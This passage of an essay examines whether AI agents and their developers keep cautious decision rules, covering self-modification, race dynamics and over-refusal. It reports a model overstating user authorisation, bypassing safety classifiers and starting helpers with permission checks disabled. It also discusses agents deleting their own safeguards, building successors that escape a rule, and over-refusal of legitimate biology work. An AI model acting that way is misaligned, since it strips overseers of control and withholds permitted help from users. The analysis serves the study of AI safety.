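A designer can also set a firm limit instead of a penalty. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, a program collects as much reward as it can while keeping another quantity, such as expected damage, within a fixed bound. One method that Dai and colleagues tested for comparison caps the reward model's score at the point where it stops tracking quality. The score stayed near the limit as intended, but the larger model's rating kept changing, and training became less stable. A limit on the wrong quantity can therefore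 restrict a program without protecting what the designer cares about.

The loss from a limit depends on how tight the limit is. Suppose the lake agent maximises its average score over A, B and C but must keep its expected score according to C above a set level. It can choose at random between opening the gate and cleaning the gravel bed.

| Lowest expected score allowed under C | Chance of opening the gate | Average score | Lost on average |
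|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 100% | 7.8 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 50% | 4.85 | 2.95 |
| 0 | 20% | 3.08 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Each extra point guaranteed under C lowers the average by 1.18 points. A designer can use that rate to decide whether the protection is worth having, without choosing an aversion coefficient. But the limit applies only to the expected score, so with the limit at 0 the agent still opens the gate one time in five. If C is true, the lake loses four hundred native trout each time the gate is opened.

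Other designs require a program to do nearly as well as a known baseline at all times. In a *conservative bandit* problem, a program chooses repeatedly among several actions, and its total reward must never fall below a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline action would have earned by then. If an untested action might pay nothing, the program has to build up a reserve before trying it. To afford n trials in advance, it must first take the baseline action m times, where

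m ≥ n · (1 − α)/α

With α at 0.1, a program must play the baseline for nine rounds for every trial of an untested action, and with α at 0.01 it must play it for 99. Suppose the baseline yields an average of 0.5 points per round and the untested action would yield 0.9. With α at 0.1, a program that plays all the required baseline rounds before starting ten trials waits 90 rounds and gives up an average of 36 points. That is most of the 40 points it could have gained by switching at once in a task of 100 rounds, but less than 1 per cent of the possible gain in a task of 10,000.

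With α at zero, the program can never risk a trial, so it loses 0.4 points every round. The agreement rule is just as strict, because it allows no loss against the default. A small tolerance would let the lake agent take some risks, provided that later gains could make up for an early loss. Later gains may not make up for opening the gate, because a single trial could wipe out the native strain, and clean gravel beds would not bring it back.

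## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep a cautious rule?

The programs in those experiments could not change how cautious they were. A more capable agent might be able to edit its own code or write a new program to take over its job. Whether it stayed cautious would then depend partly on whether it expected to do better, by its current standards, without the caution.

### Goals and the rules for pursuing them

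*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that self-improving systems will try to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which is based on the paper, explains why they will also protect those functions. If someone gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, its later actions would defeat what it wants now. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the change.

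In the same talk, however, Omohundro cites a theorem that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or be open to exploitation, which means losing resources without gaining anything it values. He expects a self-improving AI to find and remove every such weakness in itself, unless that takes too many resources. Maximin and the agreement rule both depart from expected utility, so by this argument the lake agent would replace its rule while keeping its readings.

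Even then, it would not have to open the gate, because an averaging agent that gives C enough weight also cleans the gravel bed. Avoiding exploitation is a reason to settle on some set of weights, but those weights don't have to match the agent's credences.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn the argument about goals into a theorem. They imagine a chess program that discovers a command for replacing its utility function with one that always gives the highest score. What it does depends on how it judges the future:

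| How the program judges a rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have afterwards | Issues the command and no longer cares about chess |
| By its present utility function, ignoring how the rewrite changes its later behaviour | Has no preference, so it may damage itself by accident |
| By its present utility function, allowing for its later behaviour | Leaves the function alone, because its later self would win fewer games |

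They prove that if a program of the last kind starts with an optimal policy, it will only adopt policies that score equally well on its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. It may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster.

The theorem concerns agents that maximise expected utility under a single set of beliefs, so it doesn't directly cover maximin. But Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might remove its tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility. A cautious rule is at similar risk if a designer adds it to an agent that judges its prospects by averaging. At the lake, that agent would expect to gain 5.9 points by deleting the rule. Omohundro doubts that barriers would help, because an agent with a built-in aversion to editing its own code might build a second program to do what it can't do itself.

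An agent that also uses maximin to judge rewrites has no such reason to delete the rule. It can foresee that a successor that averages would open the gate, which scores −4 under C. This agent's problem is that maximin can give different answers before and after the agent learns something.

### A plan the agent will not carry out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Maximin fits both because it compares the lowest chance of winning that each bet could have. That chance is one in three for red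 and zero for black, and it is two in three for "black or yellow" and one in three for "red or yellow".

Now suppose the agent learns something partway through. Someone draws a marble, and the agent wins 90 points if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent hears "not yellow" and then bets on red or black, again for 90 points.

| Bet after hearing "not yellow" | Worst expected score, judged before the draw | Worst expected score, judged after the news |
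|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 60 | 0 |

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with any of the 60 black and yellow marbles, whatever the mix. A plan to bet on red could win with as few as 30. Once the agent hears "not yellow", the yellow marbles can no longer make up for a shortage of black ones. There may be no black marbles, so maximin now favours red.

If the agent foresees this switch, it would sacrifice up to 30 points beforehand to prevent it, perhaps by deleting the step in its code that reconsiders the bet. It would bind itself this way out of the same caution, because maximin, applied to the whole plan, favours a guaranteed 60 points over a guaranteed 30. Binding itself was also worth up to 0.75 points to the earlier agent with a 75 per cent reliable signal.

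An averaging agent doesn't have this problem. It favours black both before and after the news if it expects more than 30 black marbles, and red both times if it expects fewer.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains such reversals by imagining a bookie who chooses the probabilities to hurt the agent. The plan changes because the bookie knows more in one version of the game than in the other. An agent that reconsiders after hearing "not yellow" acts as though the bookie also heard this before choosing what was in the urn.

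### Removing the conflict

The agent can avoid the conflict by choosing a complete policy at the start, with an action for every message it might receive, and keeping to it. Infra-Bayesianism does something similar by keeping track of how a plan would have performed if a different message had arrived. But a fixed policy has no instruction for a message the agent didn't anticipate.

A designer can instead change the set of beliefs. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that the set is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of probabilities for the messages with beliefs the agent might hold after each one, even when these come from different starting beliefs. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* shows that when the set is rectangular and every message is possible, maximin's choices before and after a message agree.

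The beliefs about the urn are not rectangular. The chance of hearing "not yellow" and the chance of red after hearing it are each between one third and 1, but they are linked because both depend on the number of black marbles. A rectangular set would allow every combination of the two chances, including combinations that imply 10 or 90 red marbles, even though the agent knows there are exactly 30.

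With the larger set, betting on black has a worst expected score of 0 even before the draw, while betting on red still has 30. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and does so. It has become consistent by ignoring something it knows, and its guaranteed score has halved.

Bastianello and colleagues propose this kind of enlargement for a group of experts who act by unanimity when they agree and by maximin when they don't. They add experts until the set is rectangular, and each new expert has a veto. In the urn example, every original expert would prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a guaranteed 50 points, since the bet is worth 60. In the enlarged group, estimates of the bet's value range from 0 to 80, so the experts no longer agree. Bastianello and colleagues accept the extra disagreement as reasonable for someone who wants to avoid uncertainty and regret. Relying on a single expert would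 also remove the inconsistency, but they see no objective way to pick the best one.

The right enlargement also depends on what information the agent will receive. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* points out that a set can be rectangular for one sequence of information and not for another. If the agent were going to hear "red" or "not red" instead, the original beliefs about the urn would already be rectangular. A designer who doesn't know what the agent will learn therefore can't be sure that the enlargement has removed the conflict.

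Minimax regret has a similar problem. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) gives a version of the rectangularity condition for regret-based rules. It also notes a case where the agent must act like an averaging agent at every step after the first to stay consistent, which would leave little of the original rule.

### Vetoes that the agent could trade away

The agreement rule can miss a sure gain if the agent makes its choices one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 points on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Either bet might lose on its own, so an agent that refuses by default turns down both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5 points.

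John Wentworth once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could work like a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto, without being exploitable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that this was a mistake, because the subagents would gain by trading their vetoes.

In one example, John and David share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, and David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before anyone offers them a swap, they could each agree to give up one veto, so that on average they eat less mushroom, more pepperoni and the same amount of anchovy.

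A similar deal is possible at the lake. Suppose a coin toss decides how the agent finds the gate. On heads it is shut, and the agent can open it or wait. On tails it is open, and the agent can leave it open or shut it and clean the gravel bed. Suppose also that shutting the gate fully reverses its effects. By default, the agent leaves the gate as it finds it. C vetoes opening the gate, and A and B veto shutting it. These are the expected scores before the toss:

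| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate as found | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Open it on heads, shut it and clean on tails | 6 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Have it open either way | 10 | 8 | −4 |
| Have it shut either way, and clean on tails | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent drops C's veto on opening the gate, and A's and B's vetoes on shutting it, it follows the second plan instead of the first. The gate is still open half the time, but when it is shut the agent cleans the gravel bed instead of waiting. The score rises under all three readings. If heads had a probability of 80 per cent, the agent could drop C's veto one time in four and the gate would still be open as often as before.

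Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal is available, in principle, whenever the committee prefers one option to another but can't rank a third option against either. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to complete them. This would undermine safety proposals that rely on such preferences, including Elliott Thornley's proposal for making agents that people can shut down.

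Completing the agent's preferences doesn't necessarily remove its caution. After the deal, the agent ranks the gravel bed first, the open gate second and waiting last. An averaging agent would give the same ranking if it gave C a weight between about 0.59 and 0.69, well above the lake agent's credence of 0.1.

*Why Not Subagents?* also lists weaknesses in the argument. The argument assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely, and that they ignore the future when they vote on a trade but consider it when they make a contract. Critics add that contracts can take a lot of time and effort to arrange and that some changes are irreversible. If opening the gate would wipe out the native strain, shutting it later couldn't bring the strain back, so C would have much less to gain from the deal.

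### Planning ahead instead of trading vetoes

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the agent can get the same gain by looking ahead, without changing its preferences. If it compares whole plans before the toss, it can rule out leaving the gate as found, because that plan is worse than the second plan under every reading.

Under one such rule, *dynamic strong maximality*, the agent discards any plan it ranks below another available plan, along with any plan it considers equal to a discarded one. As it acts, it also avoids any plan that is worse than one it could have chosen earlier. An agent that follows this rule and correctly foresees its coming choices provably never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, by its own ranking. The result extends to many cases where chance affects the outcome.

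But the rule is less cautious than the agreement rule. At the lake it excludes only the first plan in the table, so the agent may still keep the gate open either way. If the agent applies the agreement rule to whole plans, with "leave the gate as found" as the default, only the second plan passes. The agent then gets everything the deal offered and can keep its vetoes for other decisions.

Planning ahead requires knowing which choices are coming. Defenders answer that an agent that can't foresee a missed gain has no reason to rewrite itself to capture it. This is a good reply about the agent's own choice, but a designer or a training process could make the change instead. Training that rewards results over many runs could favour complete preferences even if the agent never considers rewriting itself.

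The two sides also disagree about whether an agent that follows a fixed plan still has incomplete preferences in any useful sense. Critics point out that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Defenders reply that it could equally have picked another plan, and that it may choose differently when it faces a new decision. The critics' point matters more for the native trout, because the strain's survival depends only on the plan the agent actually follows.

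Bales and colleagues suggest that an agent with incomplete preferences might escape money pumps by committing to plans or by taking its past choices into account. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to rules that look back at past options, because an option the agent can no longer choose gives it no reason to reject one it still can. Suppose the lake agent has switched from cleaning the gravel bed to opening the gate, can't switch back, and is now considering waiting. Waiting is worse than cleaning the bed under every reading, but under at least one reading it isn't worse than opening the gate.

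If Gustafsson is right, the agent needs to commit in advance, as the maximin agent did at the urn. It would probably keep that commitment, because it doesn't rank waiting above opening the gate and so has no reason to remove a rule that prevents it from waiting.

### Agents that aim for enough

A *satisficer* is an agent that looks for a good enough result instead of the best one. It may be less safe than it seems. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, which will generally achieve at least as much expected utility. This may be the easiest route if rewriting itself is simpler than working out a plan.

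A comment under the post gives an example in which an agent can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game where she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for 10 and expect 9 overall. Another comment notes that she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy in advance, because she would then plan to hold out for 10.

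The argument depends on what "enough" means. Armstrong's satisficer wants its expected utility to reach a threshold, so it would accept a tiny chance of a huge number of paperclips if the average were high enough. A different agent could maximise the average number of paperclips, counting at most 9 in any outcome. In Sally's game, this agent would expect 8.5 whether it took 9 or held out for 10, so it would gain nothing by becoming an ordinary maximiser.

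The same difference appears at the lake. Suppose the agent can hand control to a helper program that averages over the readings and will open the gate. A satisficer with a target of 1.5 points on average could average 1.9 by cleaning the gravel bed itself or 7.8 by using the helper. Both options meet the target, so its rule gives it no reason to avoid the helper. If the agent instead caps the score at 2 under each reading and averages the results, cleaning the bed scores 1.9 and using the helper scores 1.4, so it cleans the bed itself.

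A helper that an agent builds can cause harm even if the agent itself never changes. According to one comment on Armstrong's post, a satisficer may build a maximising helper to gather resources, and the helper may carry on after the satisficer has what it wanted. Maximin and the agreement rule can guard against this only if the agent counts the helper's later actions as consequences of building it. If a rule covers only what the agent does directly, the agent could treat building a helper to open the gate as harmless.

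### What determines whether the rule survives

A cautious rule can survive unchanged, survive as a commitment to a plan, or disappear. The outcome depends mainly on how the agent judges a rewrite:

| Outcome | Conditions that lead to it |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps the rule as it is | It judges rewrites by the cautious rule, and new information never reverses its plans |
| The agent keeps the rule but commits to a plan | It judges rewrites by the cautious rule, foresees a reversal or a missed gain, and can bind itself |
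| The agent discards the rule | It judges rewrites by averaging and expects the rule to lower the average, or it only checks whether a rewrite meets a target and happens to choose one without the rule |

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain may similarly have no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. A designer who wants caution to last should therefore make it part of how the agent judges whole plans, including plans to rewrite itself or build a successor, because the agent could more easily justify removing a separate check on individual actions.

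These arguments concern idealised agents that can predict what a rewrite will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agent knows which of its actions will change it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A real agent could lose its caution by mistake. If the lake agent rewrote its planning code to run faster, it might drop the check on the native strain without noticing, and it wouldn't see the error in its trout counts until it opened the gate.

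## Would developers and users keep a cautious rule under competition?

An agent that would never remove its own cautious rule can still lose customers to an agent without one. Suppose two companies offer to manage mountain lakes. One company's agent averages over the readings and opens the gate, while the other's follows the agreement rule and cleans the gravel bed. The second company's customers face a *safety tax*, which is the performance, time or money they give up by using the safer system. Here the tax is 5.9 points on average, or 0.4 if the cautious agent opens the gate and fences off a tributary for the native strain.

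Buyers may notice what a cautious rule gives up more easily than what it protects. A lake owner who counts all trout together finds a thousand more after opening the gate, but only two hundred more after cleaning the gravel bed. The total doesn't show that the lake lost four hundred native trout when the gate opened.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

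Even a small penalty for being safer can decide who wins. Suppose one of two teams sets its safety 0.1 higher than the other. If µ is 1, the safer team's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 40.5 per cent. If µ is 0.2, so that the teams' abilities are nearly equal, it falls to 12.5 per cent.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what losing means to them. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams start at the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s · e to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

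s = µ / (e · n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases so does having more teams. Teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities also adds to the danger. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it cuts them if it sees a rival close behind.

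These results assume that the race has a single finish, that only the winner's system matters, and that precautions never make a system more useful or easier to sell. All three assumptions favour recklessness. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies that enter a market late often do better than the first, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies gain less from speed and so from skimping on precautions. The race may also have no finish, though companies would still have a reason to hurry if they wanted to stay ahead.

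*To regulate or not* (2019) models two separate disadvantages for safe developers, who give up some payoff in every round and also move more slowly. If unsafe developers move 25 per cent faster, they finish in 80 rounds a project that takes safe developers 100. Only the unsafe developer bears the risk in this model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster is equally bad for every team.

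People seem to take more risks when they fear losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, better-paid unsafe development. Unsafe choices built up a private risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so participants' general taste for risk could not explain it alone. Companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, customers and regulators, which the participants did not.

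### Why a company might pay the tax anyway

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, since they, like AI developers, profit from being early. They think the most plausible answer is that liability, regulation and customers make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products.

A fine for losing native trout could have the same effect at the lake. A fine worth more than 0.4 points would make the fence worth building. If the fence weren't an option, the fine would have to exceed 5.9 points before the supplier preferred the gravel bed to the gate. Liability therefore works best where someone has already found a careful option that gives up little value.

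Askell and colleagues give several reasons why these incentives may be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Many of the people harmed won't be customers. A court can't recover more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent the largest disasters. Companies can also move to another country to escape regulation.

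Agreements between companies could help them keep a cautious rule while still competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot if everyone is careful and lose a lot if nobody is. They also expect it to be easier when a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest. The usual view is that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper, this view overestimates the prize, underrates the risks and ignores that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the paper is right, a careful developer is not simply making a sacrifice.

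### How often models refuse harmless requests

The most closely measured safety tax in deployed AI is *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request. XSTest, a 2023 test set, included 250 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Both also included harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would never over-refuse.

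Developers now run similar tests before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, compares several models on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. It reports results for the model alone, which programmers reach through the API, and for the model on Claude.ai, where it also receives Anthropic's standing instructions.

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests: API | The same: Claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests: API | The same: Claude.ai |
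|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Every model was both safer and more prone to over-refusal on the website. The website version of Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to almost five more harmful requests per 100, and refused about one more harmless request per 300. That is a small increase in over-refusal for the added safety. The trade-off also isn't fixed, because Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on all four measures.

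These figures leave out the most restrictive safeguards, separate programs called classifiers that screen for dangerous topics. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted the false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it reported that a revised classifier had cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, though professional biology research was still largely blocked.

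The safeguards had a small effect on average but a large one on a few users. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5 per cent of sessions triggered any of them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the weaker model took over on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A virologist might reasonably look for another supplier, even though a customer who writes contracts would hardly notice such a safeguard.

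Much of the reduction in lost value came from the choice of fallback, because a customer who gets an answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal. Anthropic also offers vetted organisations a version of the same model with looser safeguards, which reduces the loss for people who can show a legitimate need.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers also publish rules stating what safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a dangerous model. Some of these rules now depend on what competitors do.

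If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for that type of risk. The rationale is that the rival's release has already made the world more dangerous and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI wrote in a later document on legal requirements that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

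The last condition limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. If every developer had to stay more protective than its rivals, the least protective one could never use the clause, so safeguards could not fall below its level. But a rival with no such rule could keep lowering its safeguards, and OpenAI could then lower its own, as long as they stayed slightly stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. Semafor described this as dropping a pledge to pause and quoted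 an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the policy's danger thresholds, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and favoured competitiveness. Some of the strongest security measures might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Competition was only part of this explanation, but it is central to the policy itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

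The policy keeps some commitments that depend on the state of the race:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their level of protection, and delay if necessary |
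| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a bigger lead allows more safety. None of the three commitments requires a delay when the race is close and rivals are careless, which is when the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but outsiders can't easily check this statement of intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

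Both companies' reasoning depends on the default, meaning what happens if they wait. If another operator is certain to open the lake's gate, waiting scores 10, 8 and −4, the same as opening it, and C's veto no longer saves any native trout. That argument is sound when the rival has already acted, which OpenAI's clause requires. It is weaker when each company relaxes its rule because it expects the other to, since they may then cause the danger that each assumed would arise anyway.

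### Agents that act without asking

Users notice at once when an agent stops to ask permission, and many users of Anthropic's coding agent switched off permission requests to avoid the interruptions. The automated check that is now the default interrupts people less, so they are more likely to leave it on. But it doesn't let the user say which of two readings of a goal was right, and an agent with no one to ask must rely on its own rule for choosing.

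Agents sometimes bypass or disable checks themselves. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or malfunctioning permission checks. It sometimes did so by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs the company monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A developer that rewards finished tasks may therefore weaken deference without intending to.

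### From refusals to ambiguous goals

No deployed system is known to apply maximin or the agreement rule to translations of its goal, so this evidence is relevant to such rules only by analogy. Refusals concern what users might do with an answer, and company policies govern people rather than a program's choices.

A cautious goal rule may be harder to keep than a rule against helping people make weapons. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, the harm can become public and damage the developer's reputation, but a customer whose agent follows a wrong reading of its goal may see only good results. The lake's owner would have to commission genetic tests to learn what the gate had done. A supplier would gain little from a precaution whose benefit its customers can't observe.

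A cautious rule would also be easier to keep if it applied only when readings conflict, because most everyday tasks probably don't depend on a disputed translation. If readings conflicted in one task in a hundred and the rule lost three quarters of the value of each, the total loss would be less than 1 per cent, assuming tasks of equal value. A rule that let far-fetched readings like D block ordinary work would lose value on everyday tasks too, and few customers would pay for an agent that always waits.

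Some evidence suggests that caution can be compatible with commercial success. Anthropic says it put its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons into use in 2025 at reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such policies. When the law sets the same requirements for every large developer, careful developers lose less business to the others. This shows that companies can afford some caution, but not that customers will pay extra for it. The evidence also comes from Anthropic, which markets itself partly on safety.
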